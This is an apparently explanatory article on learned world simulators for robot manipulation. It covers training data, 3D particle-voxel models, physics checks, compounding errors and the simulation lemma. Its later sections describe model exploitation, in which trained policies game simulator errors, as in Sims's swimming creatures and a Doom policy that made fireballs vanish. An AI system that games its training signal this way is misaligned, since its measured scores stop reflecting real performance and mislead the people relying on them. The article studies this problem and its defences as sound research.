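The paper calls the two kinds of data comparable, which fits the results for the first two policies. But π0.5, a large pretrained vision-language-action model, did about 16 points worse with simulated data than with real data. With so few trials, the difference could partly be chance, but the model's scores tended to rise as the share of real data increased.

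The researchers also needed 600 real episodes to train the simulator, which they then used to collect 100 simulated ones. Play is easier to record than skilled demonstrations, but the method saves robot time only if engineers want many more demonstrations of the same task or reuse the simulator for other work, such as testing policies. Each of the six tasks had its own data, and the researchers restricted some of the motions. In the T-pushing task, for example, the grippers could move only in a plane.

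### Adding 3D structure

A model that predicts flat images can show the block in one place from the front camera and in another from the wrist camera. Wang, Chou and colleagues designed 3D World Simulator to prevent this by predicting one three-dimensional scene and drawing every view from it (*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, 2026).

The input is a cloud of coloured points from depth cameras. Each point has a position, a colour and, if the fingertips have touch sensors, a touch reading. The encoder sorts the points into small cubes called *voxels* and compresses these into a coarse grid of latents. The decoder refines the grid, estimates which voxels are occupied, and places particles in them. Each particle is a *3D Gaussian*, a soft coloured blob with a size, orientation and opacity. The program can draw a set of these blobs from any angle.

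The voxel grid makes the dynamics network easier to train because each voxel stays in the same place whatever moves through it. A point cloud has no fixed order, and its number of points changes from frame to frame, so it would not give the network a stable target. Earlier 3D models often tracked individual particles through time, which is difficult when cloth folds over itself or a hand covers the object.

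The dynamics network predicts the next grid directly, without diffusion. During training it runs for $K$ steps on its own predictions, with the loss

$$L = \frac{e_1 + \gamma e_2 + \dots + \gamma^{K-1} e_K}{K},$$

where $e_k$ is the squared error of the $k$-th predicted grid. With $K = 1$, the network would only ever practise on real inputs. The researchers raise $K$ gradually, so that it learns to continue from its own output, and choose $\gamma$ so that later steps count for less.

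The simulator was trained on about 200 episodes, or two hours, for each of six tasks, and it runs at 50 steps a second. Over 200 predicted frames, its images and shapes were closer to the recordings than those of six other models. Interactive World Simulator did poorly in this comparison, with an image score (PSNR, where higher is better) of 12.6, against 25.8 in its own paper. The lower score corresponds to about twenty times the squared error. The later comparison used different tasks, several camera views, and a third as much data per task. A learned simulator's score in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another, even when the architecture is the same.

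Across four types of policy, those trained on 100 simulated demonstrations did about as well on the real robot, on average, as those trained on 100 real demonstrations. In a part-assembly task, simulated data with touch readings gave much better results than real data from cameras alone.

The 3D structure guarantees that the views agree, but it contains no law of motion, so nothing in the grid stops a block from shrinking or sinking into the table. The model also covers only a workspace marked out by hand, and the project page for its online demonstration warns that the cloth "will look strange" if the user moves the arms to positions the training data doesn't cover.

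*Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) combines a simple simulator with a video model. The simulator moves the robot and objects according to explicit rules for grasping, carrying, releasing and gravity, and the video model turns the crude result into realistic images. The simulator carries cloth and rope as if they were rigid, and the video model makes them hang. An engineer can compare the video with the simulator's positions, but those positions are wrong for the hanging part of a cloth.

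### What the recordings contain

An engineer using a hand-coded engine can simulate a missed grasp without having recorded one, because the equations of contact still apply. A learned simulator has to learn such behaviour from its data.

Most robot recordings are demonstrations for policies to imitate, so nearly all of them show success. If a block rises every time the gripper closes and lifts, a model can predict the recordings well by raising the block whenever it receives those two commands, without learning that the fingers must be on either side of the block. When a policy closes the gripper two centimetres too far to the left, the model may show the block rising anyway. Yin and colleagues call this *hallucinated success* and found it to be the most common failure of models trained on demonstrations or human play.

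The researchers collected different data by letting the robot play by itself. A vision-language model generates an instruction based on the scene, such as pushing an object forward or stacking it, and a vision-language-action policy tries to carry it out. The instructions are often worded unusually, which makes the policy less predictable and leads to more of the misses, slips and collisions that the simulator needs in its training data. Joint limits keep the arm safe, and when an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the language model generates an instruction to bring it back. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision, and the researchers collected 30 hours of data in total.

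Most of this material is repetitive and shows the arm moving through empty space. The researchers therefore used a standard image-recognition network to measure how far each image was from typical images of successful runs, and ordered the material by that distance. Training began with the most typical images and gradually added the unusual ones. Models trained on free play by human operators often made blurry predictions despite the variety in that data, possibly because people moved the arm in ways that policies do not.

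Video without recorded actions is far more plentiful than video with them. It can teach a model what objects look like and that a released block falls, but not which command opens the gripper. Developers therefore tend to combine the two kinds of video. *WorldLine* (2026) describes a model that learned general motion from more than 10,000 hours of robot video without actions, then learned to follow commands using over 2,000 hours with actions, from more than ten types of robot. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) uses a similar mixture and warns that a model that responds too weakly to actions may confuse grasping with releasing.

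### Learning from a physics engine first

A physics engine can supply failures in any quantity, and it records every action. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, use one to train a world model before it meets a real robot. Their method, SimDist, works as follows:

1. Train an expert policy in the engine, with access to the exact state, and keep copies from earlier in its training.
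2. Generate rollouts that switch between the expert and the weaker copies, with bursts of random actions, so that the data include mistakes and recoveries.
3. Train a world model on these rollouts. It consists of an encoder, latent dynamics, and networks that predict the reward and the long-term value of a situation.
4. Run it on the real robot. At each step a planner tries out many action sequences in the model and favours those with the highest predicted return.
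5. Train the dynamics further on the real recordings and keep the other networks fixed.

The mistakes in step 2 were essential. In simulated tests, the full method inserted a peg in 90% of attempts, compared with 10% when it used the same amount of data from the expert alone. The planner considers many bad actions, and a model trained only on good actions cannot predict the results of bad ones.

With 15 to 30 minutes of data from real robots, SimDist improved greatly on two assembly and two walking tasks, and it typically scored about twice as high as the other methods. In one task, a Unitree Go2 with plastic-wrapped feet walked up a Teflon-covered slope. Before the extra training, the model predicted that a foot would hold when it actually slipped. Afterwards it predicted the slip, and its average error on a run kept out of training fell from 0.076 to 0.019.

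Until that last stage, the model has the engine's reality gap plus its own errors in imitating the engine. A model trained on the simulator with a flat table and a friction coefficient of 0.30 could match that simulator perfectly and still predict that a fast block sliding down the tilted table will stop nine centimetres short of where it actually does. Training on real downhill slides would correct this error, but those recordings may be little help in predicting a push across the slope.

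Levy and colleagues call the last stage system identification. It serves the same purpose as calibrating a physics engine, but it changes the weights of a network, and nobody can read the friction of Teflon from those weights. It also leaves part of the gap in place. The reward and value networks still score situations based on their training in the engine, so they may give a high score to a walking speed that the real floor cannot support. The researchers argue that the scores mostly carry over, since a peg has to reach the hole in both simulation and reality. In their example with two real runs from the same start, the predicted value rose during the successful run and stayed lower during the failed one.

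## Which physics checks still work on a learned simulator

An engineer can test a physics engine by comparing it with a real robot. Because people wrote the engine's equations, she can also check that the program solves them correctly, enter measured values, and trace errors to the faulty line of code. A learned simulator supports only weaker versions of some of these other checks and barely supports the rest.

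| Check | Hand-coded simulator | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the stated equations | Use a case with an exact solution and shrink the time step | No equations; use new recordings, or the engine that produced the training data |
| Enter a measured value | Weigh the block and type in its mass | Usually no input for it |
| Extrapolate by a known law | Reasonable as long as the law holds | Needs recordings from the new conditions |
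| Look for violated conservation laws | Works, and numerical drift shrinks with the time step | Works on motion measured from the output, with more noise |
| Trace a fault to a line of code | Often possible | Possible for the surrounding software, not for the weights |
| Keep old test results after a change | Yes, for anything the change cannot affect | Only for parts that stay frozen |

### No equations to compare with

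With a friction coefficient of 0.30, the wooden block released at 1 metre per second should stop after 170 millimetres, and a physics engine's answer approaches that value as its time step shrinks. A learned simulator predicts at the interval of the recordings it was trained on, say a twentieth of a second, so it has no step to shrink. A diffusion model can be run with more rounds of noise removal, but this only brings its output closer to what the network has learned, which may be a slide of 150 millimetres.

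If the training data came from a physics engine, the learned simulator's prediction for any push can be checked by running the same push in that engine. If the data came from a real table, predictions can only be checked against further recordings.

Another approach is to work out which law a model's behaviour implies. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would be exact.

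They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. To see which law the network had used, they applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits the data. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

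The network didn't need forces to predict orbits, though. It could have fitted an ellipse to the past positions, roughly as Kepler predicted planets before Newton. So its orbits were right even though its forces were nonsense, which is good enough for an engineer who only wants orbits like those in the training data. But its near-perfect predictions didn't show how it would behave on a related task.

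*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) followed up with similar synthetic data and found that the outcome depended on how many past positions the network received. A network given a long history fitted ellipses, while one given only two past positions computed gravitational forces internally. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's location and velocity, from which Newton's laws determine its next position, but they are too few to fit an ellipse. A network's design can therefore push it towards the law. A robot simulator may struggle to use this approach, because it needs a longer memory to keep track of a block hidden behind the gripper.

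### Beyond the recorded speeds

Suppose the recordings contain slides at up to 1 metre per second, and the policy releases the block at 2 metres per second. By Coulomb's law, it slides 0.68 metres. A predictor that uses the nearest recorded case gives 0.17 metres, a quarter of the true distance, and one that extends the recorded curve in a straight line gives 0.51 metres. All three methods can give the same distances for every slide below 1 metre per second, so we cannot distinguish them using held-out recordings from that range.

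Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested video models in this way. They made simulated videos of coloured balls that moved at constant speed, collided, or fell in an arc, and trained diffusion models from scratch on up to 3 million of these videos. Each model received the first three frames of a new video and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

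The test used a simple law: a single ball keeps the speed it has in the opening frames. Inside the training range, a model with 310 million weights had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method produced on correct videos. For balls with sizes or speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

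The models seemed to copy training examples that resembled the new case, but not always in ways that matter physically. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, it could turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues found that colour had the most influence on which examples the models matched, followed by size, velocity and shape. A robot simulator that did the same might predict how a new block slides from a recorded block of the same colour instead of one with the same friction.

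The model did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained four objects chosen from eight types. When the training set grew from 6 combinations to 60, with more videos as well, the share of implausible videos for unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. An engineer may therefore not need to record every arrangement of objects on the table, but she does need recordings that cover the full range of speeds.

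These were small models from 2024 that had not been pretrained on general video. Current models are far larger and trained on far more data, but they still followed stated physical conditions poorly in 2026 tests.

### A friction value with nowhere to go

If waxing a table lowers its measured friction coefficient to 0.20, an engineer can enter the new value in a hand-coded physics engine. Most learned robot simulators have no input for it. General video generators accept text, so researchers have tested whether stating the value in the text works instead. Those generators received no robot actions, so the results are limited evidence about simulators built for robots.

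In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted three open video generators for simple scenes, such as a ball falling under different strengths of gravity. They tracked the object and fitted the equation of motion to recover the value each video actually showed. On videos from an ordinary simulator, this method recovered the true values almost exactly.

A video generator starts from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. In one generator, CogVideoX, objects in clips from one seed fell at about 11.4 metres per second squared, whatever gravity between 5 and 15 the prompt described. In clips from another seed, they fell at about 7.1. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether such failures happen because the generator returns to one default value or because it copies the nearest familiar one. Neither explanation predicted the results in any of the eight cases with enough data,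 but the seed clearly explained most of the variation in five of them.

An average over many seeds would hide this pattern, so a learned simulator needs to be tested with several seeds per condition, and each result reported separately. The study's coverage is limited, however. It did not use the latest generators, and for ten of the eighteen pairs of generator and physical parameter, no clip contained motion that the method could fit. The friction results were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

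In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten generators on scenes with several objects, such as a sliding book that may knock over a can. They replayed each scene in a physics engine with many values of one parameter and picked the value that best reproduced the motion in the video. They had to hold the other parameters fixed because a sliding object's deceleration depends only on the product of friction and gravity. A deceleration of 2.94 metres per second squared could come from a friction coefficient of 0.30 under Earth's gravity or 0.60 under half that gravity.

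On correct videos, the typical error of this method was 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for initial speed. The lowest errors from any generator were 73.5%, 68.7% and 53.5%, respectively. Some of this error reflects missing rather than wrong motion, because results that could not be measured counted as 100% errors. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity (1.62 m/s²), the generator with the lowest gravity error produced a fall at 11.8 m/s².

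Developers can add a dedicated input for such values. Li and colleagues trained one generator further on simulated videos and added a network that encodes the requested numbers. For types of interaction excluded from this training, the gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, and the error in initial speed fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the added network from that of the further training, but it makes a friction setting in a learned simulator look feasible. The engineer would still have to test whether setting it to 0.20 produces slides with a friction of 0.20. In a hand-coded engine, that result follows from the friction equation.

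### Can a model infer friction by watching?

A robot simulator could also pick up the friction from the motion that it has just observed. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested this with DreamerV3, the compact latent model from Hafner's group, on a simulated two-legged walker. Their measure is the *imagined Kinematic-Consistency Error*:

$$\text{iKCE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\hat x_{t+1} - \text{kin}(\hat x_t)\big\|^2.$$

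Here $\hat x_t$ is the predicted height and vertical speed of the walker's body, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\text{kin}$ computes where the body would be one step later if its velocity stayed constant. The measure is therefore zero if no force changes the motion.

The sliding block shows why this can reveal friction. In one 25-millisecond step, the block slows by 0.074 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.30, and by 0.049 with a coefficient of 0.20. The squared error is therefore more than twice as large on the rougher table. A simulator that accounts for friction should show this difference, while one that ignores it gives the same value on both tables.

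Schäfer and colleagues varied the walker's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. In MuJoCo, which stood in for reality, the measure rose by about two thirds as friction fell tenfold, but it stayed flat in the learned model's predictions. The policy's average reward in MuJoCo fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth.

The model had trained only at normal friction, so it could not have learned about slippery ground. The researchers therefore trained a second model with varied friction. Its predictions were also flat, but the trend in MuJoCo was now only half as steep, and the difference between the two trends was no longer statistically clear. Despite the flat predictions, the policy trained inside this second model walked well at every friction in the range. The earlier collapse in reward therefore came from a policy that had never trained on slippery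 ground.

Before each prediction, the model received only five observations, covering an eighth of a second of walking. This is less than one stride and may contain too little slipping to reveal the friction. The title's claim that the model merely extends the current motion is also too strong, because over 16 steps its predictions departed from constant velocity about 180 times as much as MuJoCo's did. The experiment does show that this model's predictions did not respond to friction when it received so few observations. Schäfer and colleagues suggest testing longer inputs next, of up to 64 steps.

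### Conserved quantities

Conservation laws apply to any predicted motion, whatever produced it. Some checks need only the video. For example, a block that nobody touches should not speed up on a level table, shrink, or pass through another block. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores generated videos as pass or fail on five such rules, covering unforced motion, solid objects, liquids, impenetrability and gravity.

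Energy and momentum are harder to check, because a video does not show mass and speeds must be estimated from successive frames. Suppose one pixel covers a millimetre, the video has 20 frames a second, and each tracked position may be off by one pixel in either direction. The speed of a block moving at 1 metre per second is then uncertain by up to 0.04 metres per second, and its kinetic energy by about 8%. Smaller violations can't be distinguished from measurement error. A hand-coded engine reports exact positions and speeds, so even a small drift is detectable, and rerunning the simulation with a shorter time step indicates whether the cause is numerical.

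Zidan and colleagues conclude that current video models reproduce regularities, such as objects generally falling, without enforcing physical laws as hard constraints. A hundred rollouts without a violation therefore give only statistical evidence about the next one. Tests should also include chains of events, such as a block falling, landing and then hitting another. In *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally did worse on cases that combined several laws than on cases that involved only one.

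A simulator can also pass a conservation check by generating no motion, since every quantity stays constant when a block doesn't move. Li and colleagues found that repeating the first frame scored higher on PSNR, a standard measure of image similarity, than any of the ten generators. The highest-scoring generator barely moved its objects and had the largest gravity error.

Scores from automatic judges cannot replace measurements of motion. Khanbayov and Kurban used a vision-language model to rate how physical their clips looked. It gave 5 out of 5 to a clip that dissolved into noise and 1 out of 5 to a clean fall. Even agreement with people may not be enough. The overall score in Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026), *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, correlates above 0.93 with human preferences, but when a network translated generated videos into commands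 for a real robot, the success rate was close to zero for most models.

### Finding the cause of an error

Zhou and colleagues traced a can flying out of a basket to a single threshold in PhysX. A learned simulator also depends on ordinary code, for example to scale actions and match them with frames, and faults in that code also have a specific location. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the software for LTX-Video, another of their generators, never computed a setting it needed. They fixed this, but the output remained incoherent at every resolution and in every scene they tried, so they had to leave that test out.

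When an error comes from the model's weights, there is no line of code to inspect. Engineers can change the training data or the model's design, retrain it, and see whether the error goes away. In Kang and colleagues' red squares example, the researchers could tell which pairing of colour and shape the model had learned because they had deliberately put those pairings in the training data.

*RoboScape* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot video model with two added training tasks meant to teach it physics. One is to predict how far away each part of the image is, and the other is to keep moving points on an object looking consistent from frame to frame. To see what each task contributed, the researchers trained versions without them.

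| Version | Error in predicted depth | Response to actions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 0.360 | 3.34 |
| Without the depth task | 0.392 | 3.49 |
| Without the moving-points task | 0.342 | 2.95 |
| Without either | 0.357 | 1.99 |

The two tasks clearly improved the response to actions. Removing the depth task made depth worse, as expected, but removing both tasks made it slightly better than in the full model. The tasks' effects on depth therefore interact, and some of the differences may be no larger than those between two training runs of the same model. Checking this would require repeated runs, and training the full model takes about a day on 32 data-centre graphics processors.

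### Retesting after retraining

If an engineer changes the friction coefficient in a physics engine from 0.30 to 0.28, earlier tests of a freely falling block remain valid because friction plays no part in free fall. Training a neural network further, however, usually changes nearly all its weights, which may change any of its predictions.

The one-weight model of the sliding block, which multiplies the speed by $w$ at every step, shows the problem. Training on a slide that starts at 1 metre per second gave $w = 0.853$. The engineer then adds a slide that starts at 2 metres per second, where the true next speed is 1.853. The best compromise by least squares is

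$$w = \frac{1 \times 0.853 + 2 \times 1.853}{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.912.$$

The prediction for the new case is now nearly right, at 1.82, but the prediction for the old case has risen from 0.853 to 0.912. A larger network could fit both slides, but only repeating the old test would show whether it did.

The same thing happens in real models. PhysRVG and VideoGPA are versions of the video generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B that other teams trained further. Li and colleagues measured the errors of these two models and of two more versions that they trained on their own data, one with more detailed prompts than the other.

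| Version | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 130.3% | 85.8% |
| PhysRVG | 140.3% | 77.7% | 93.4% |
| VideoGPA | 86.5% | 101.1% | 91.1% |
| Li and colleagues, standard prompts | 69.1% | 70.6% | 45.6% |
| Li and colleagues, detailed prompts | 69.1% | 87.6% | 67.3% |

PhysRVG reduced the friction error but increased the other two. The version with detailed prompts reduced all three errors. Another test uses pairs of similar scenes with different outcomes, such as a slow book that leaves a can standing and a faster one that tips it over, and a model has to get both right. The score on this test rose from 0 to 14.3% with standard prompts but fell from 8.3% to 4.8% with detailed ones. The test has only 51 pairs of videos, so the drop could be due to chance.

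An engineer who retrains a learned simulator therefore has to rerun every test, including those unrelated to the new data, and record which weights produced each result. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they did not pin the versions of the generators they downloaded, so someone who repeats their study may get different ones.

Freezing part of the network saves some of this work. Simulation Distillation first trains a model in a physics engine, then updates only the dynamics on the real robot. A test of whether the reward network scores a given latent state correctly therefore stays valid, but a test of a whole rollout does not, because the rollout depends on the updated dynamics.

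Physics engines need retesting too when a change affects shared code. Zhou and colleagues also ran unrelated tasks after they corrected the PhysX threshold. Unlike someone changing a learned simulator, they could read what the threshold did and judge where trouble was likely.

### How much of the difference is one of degree

Physics engines don't pass all of these checks either. Entering a measured friction value can make an engine's predictions worse, as it did for the cube that Acosta and colleagues tossed. Extrapolation also fails if the equation is wrong, and nothing in a formula shows when it is being used outside the range where it holds.

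The case for engines is even weaker for soft materials. If an engine simulates flung cloth as badly as those in the motion-capture tests did, the fact that it solves its equations correctly is little reason to prefer it. A model trained on recordings of the same cloth may well predict its motion better, at least for flings like those in the recordings.

Developers can also build physical laws into a learned model. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), whose network had Newton's laws of motion in its structure and did recover the law of gravitation from orbits. For the block, the engineer could fix the form of the prediction as

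$$v_{t+h} = \max\big(0,\; v_t - h\,a(v_t)\big), \qquad a(v_t) \ge 0,$$

and let a network supply only the deceleration $a$. The simulated block can then never speed up by itself, whatever the training data contain. This makes one conservation check unnecessary, but the network can still give the wrong deceleration at 2 metres per second. RoboScape's extra tasks offer less protection, because they discourage inconsistent predictions during training and do not rule them out afterwards.

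Much of the difference is therefore one of degree. Both kinds of simulator need real recordings, can fail outside the conditions of those recordings, and can break when modified. Verification is the exception because an engineer can separate errors in solving a physics engine's equations from errors in the equations themselves. A purely learned model has no equations, so she sees only the total error.

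In practice, a learned simulator can need many more tests than a hand-coded physics engine. If a policy will push blocks at up to 2 metres per second, a few fast slides may be enough for an engineer to confirm that Coulomb's law of friction still holds at those speeds. The hand-coded engine can then use the law for other blocks whose friction she has measured. With a learned simulator, she would want fast slides on each surface and in each direction that the policy is likely to use.

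## How errors accumulate and how policies exploit them

A simulator can predict the next twentieth of a second almost perfectly and still mispredict how a whole task will turn out. Small errors add up over a rollout, and training tends to lead a policy to situations where the simulator overestimates how well the policy performs. Both problems occur in hand-coded and learned simulators.

### From one step to a whole task

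Suppose a task takes 200 steps, or 10 seconds at 20 commands per second, and a simulator gets the outcome of each step wrong with a probability of at most 0.001. The simulated and real runs then agree throughout with a probability of at least $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, and when they agree, both succeed or both fail. The two success rates can therefore differ by at most about 18 percentage points. Adding up the 200 error probabilities gives a slightly looser limit of 20 points. The difference reaches the 18-point limit only if every mismatched run succeeds in simulation and fails in reality, or every one does the reverse, so it is usually smaller.

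For smooth motion, the size of the error matters more than its probability. Let $e_t$ be the position error after $t$ steps. If every step adds a new error $\delta$ and multiplies the existing one by $L$, then

$$e_{t+1} = L e_t + \delta, \qquad e_T = \delta\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $T\delta$ if $L = 1$. With a new error of 1 millimetre per step, the result after 100 steps depends almost entirely on $L$.

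| $L$ | Error after 100 steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 cm | A gripper whose controller keeps steering it to a fixed target |
| 1 | 10 cm | A block that slides at slightly the wrong speed |
| 1.05 | 2.6 m | A robot that has begun to tip over |

In the last row, the total error passes 10 centimetres after 37 steps. Halving the error added at each step to half a millimetre delays this only to step 50, so making one-step predictions more accurate helps little when the motion itself amplifies errors.

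### The simulation lemma

The argument about probabilities has a general form called the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two environments with the same states and actions and with rewards between 0 and 1. In every state, the simulated reward may be wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and the simulated probabilities of the next state may differ from the real ones by at most $\epsilon_T$, summed over all next states. (This sum is twice the mismatch probability, so a probability of 0.001 means $\epsilon_T = 0.002$.) For any policy and starting state, the expected scores then satisfy

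$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that count towards the score. It is squared in the second term, so errors in the predicted motion matter more as tasks get longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, correct rewards and a mismatch probability of 0.001, the scores can differ by up to 9.9 out of a possible 100.

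With a mismatch probability of 0.02, the formula gives 198, which is more than the highest possible score. Lobel and Parr explain that the formula counts a new mismatch at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong. They prove a tighter bound by tracking how much of the two distributions still overlaps, as in the $0.999^{200}$ calculation above. In this case, their bound is 66.

The lemma's assumptions rarely hold for a robot. The error limit has to apply in every state, and the policy has to observe the full state, which Kearns and Singh concede may be impractical. The measure of error is also unsuitable for precise positions. A deterministic simulator that is 1 millimetre off at every step never predicts exactly the right state, so $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2 and the lemma gives no useful limit. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) give a variant that measures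 errors by distance. It requires the expected score to change smoothly with the state, which they say is generally impossible to verify in their setting. The score may not change smoothly when a gripper closes near the edge of a block, because a millimetre can be the difference between success and failure.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version of the bound, which uses the average error on the recorded data instead of the largest error anywhere. The average is much easier to measure, but this version adds a second term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Low error on the recorded data is therefore reassuring only for policies that behave much like the one that collected it.

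### Why optimisation finds the errors

Training changes the policy to raise its simulated score. Suppose an optimiser chooses among 1,000 ways of grasping a slippery block, the best of which succeeds 60% of the time in reality. The simulator predicts the success rates of 999 grasps correctly. In the remaining grasp, the fingers close beside the block, but the simulator shows the block rising every time. The simulator's average error across all the grasps is only 0.1 percentage points, but the optimiser picks this grasp because its simulated success rate is 100%, and the robot fails to lift the block every time.

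Errors with no overall bias cause a milder form of the same problem. If all 1,000 grasps really succeed half the time, and the simulator's estimates scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate will average about 66%. The more candidates the optimiser compares, the larger the overestimate for the grasp it picks tends to be.

When a policy scores well by relying on a simulator's errors, researchers call this *model exploitation*. It happens because the optimiser only compares scores. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator loses at most twice their bound in reality, but this guarantee also requires a limit on the error in every state, including states nobody has recorded.

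### Two cases in hand-coded physics

Exploitation is an old problem in physics engines. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by repeatedly copying, varying and selecting them. In one account, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors in fast motion. Evolution produced creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from these errors and moved through the water at high speed.

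Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift across the floor. In policy training, navigation robots similarly learned to slide along simulated walls.

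These collections show that exploitation happens, but not how often. Lehman's group chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions because they were surprising. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, adds 26 accounts from across machine learning, so the problem isn't limited to digital evolution.

### A learned simulator of a video game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a learned simulator of a scene from the video game Doom, using data from 10,000 games played with random actions. Monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small policy entirely inside the learned simulator, using CMA-ES, the search method from the Go2 calibration.

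In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting in some rollouts. Certain movements also made fireballs vanish after they had begun to form. Neither trick works in the actual game. The policy also received the simulator's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber believe made such tricks easier to find.

They countered this by raising the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how widely its predictions vary. The table gives average scores for policies trained at different temperatures.

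| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy almost reached the maximum of 2,100 steps in simulation but did slightly worse in the actual game than random actions, which averaged 210. This was partly because the simulated monsters failed to shoot at that setting, whatever the player did, so the policy had no chance to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy did better in the game than in the simulator and comfortably passed the 750 steps needed to solve the task.

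A high temperature makes a trick unreliable, but it also makes the simulated game harder, and at 1.30 the score in the actual game fell again. The low-temperature policies scored best in simulation, so the researchers could not have chosen the right temperature from the simulated scores and had to find it by playing the actual game.

### Short rollouts from real states

One defence is to stop each simulated rollout before its errors grow large. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, call their version model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. It repeats these steps:

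1. Train several networks on all the real data so far. Such a group is called an *ensemble*.
2. Run the current policy in the real environment and add the results to the data.
3. Pick many recorded states at random. From each one, run the policy for $k$ steps in the learned model, choosing a network from the ensemble at random for each step.
4. Improve the policy using these short rollouts.

The rollouts start throughout the task, so the policy can practise its end without simulating everything before it. One version of the researchers' bound simplifies to

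$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the expected score with $k$ simulated steps, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has changed since the data collection, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. Longer rollouts reduce the first term, because they show more of what the new policy does, but they increase the second. Simulating even one step improves the bound only if $\epsilon_m$ is smaller than $\epsilon_\pi$. If it is half as large and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the best length is 69 steps.

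Engineers can't normally measure $\epsilon_m$ in advance. A stricter version of the bound uses only the error on the old policy's data, and it is always best at $k = 0$, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues therefore also measured the model's error and found that it grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

MBPO was tested on standard tasks in MuJoCo, which stood in for reality. In a task with a four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 steps in MuJoCo to match the score that a leading model-free method reached after 3 million. In a hopping task, single-step rollouts of the learned model gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The policies did not seem to exploit the model, whose predicted scores tended to be too low.

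Short rollouts are less useful when the reward comes late. If a policy earns its only reward after 200 steps, a five-step rollout almost never includes it, so training depends on a second network that estimates future rewards and can also be wrong. Short rollouts also cannot replace a full test, because success at a task depends on the whole run. A fixed rollout length may suit one part of the task but not another, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts the length according to where the model appears reliable.

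### Penalising uncertain predictions

If the robot cannot collect new data, nothing in reality corrects a policy that has found an error. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, is designed for this case. It trains an ensemble on fixed recordings and makes short rollouts as MBPO does, but subtracts a penalty from every predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

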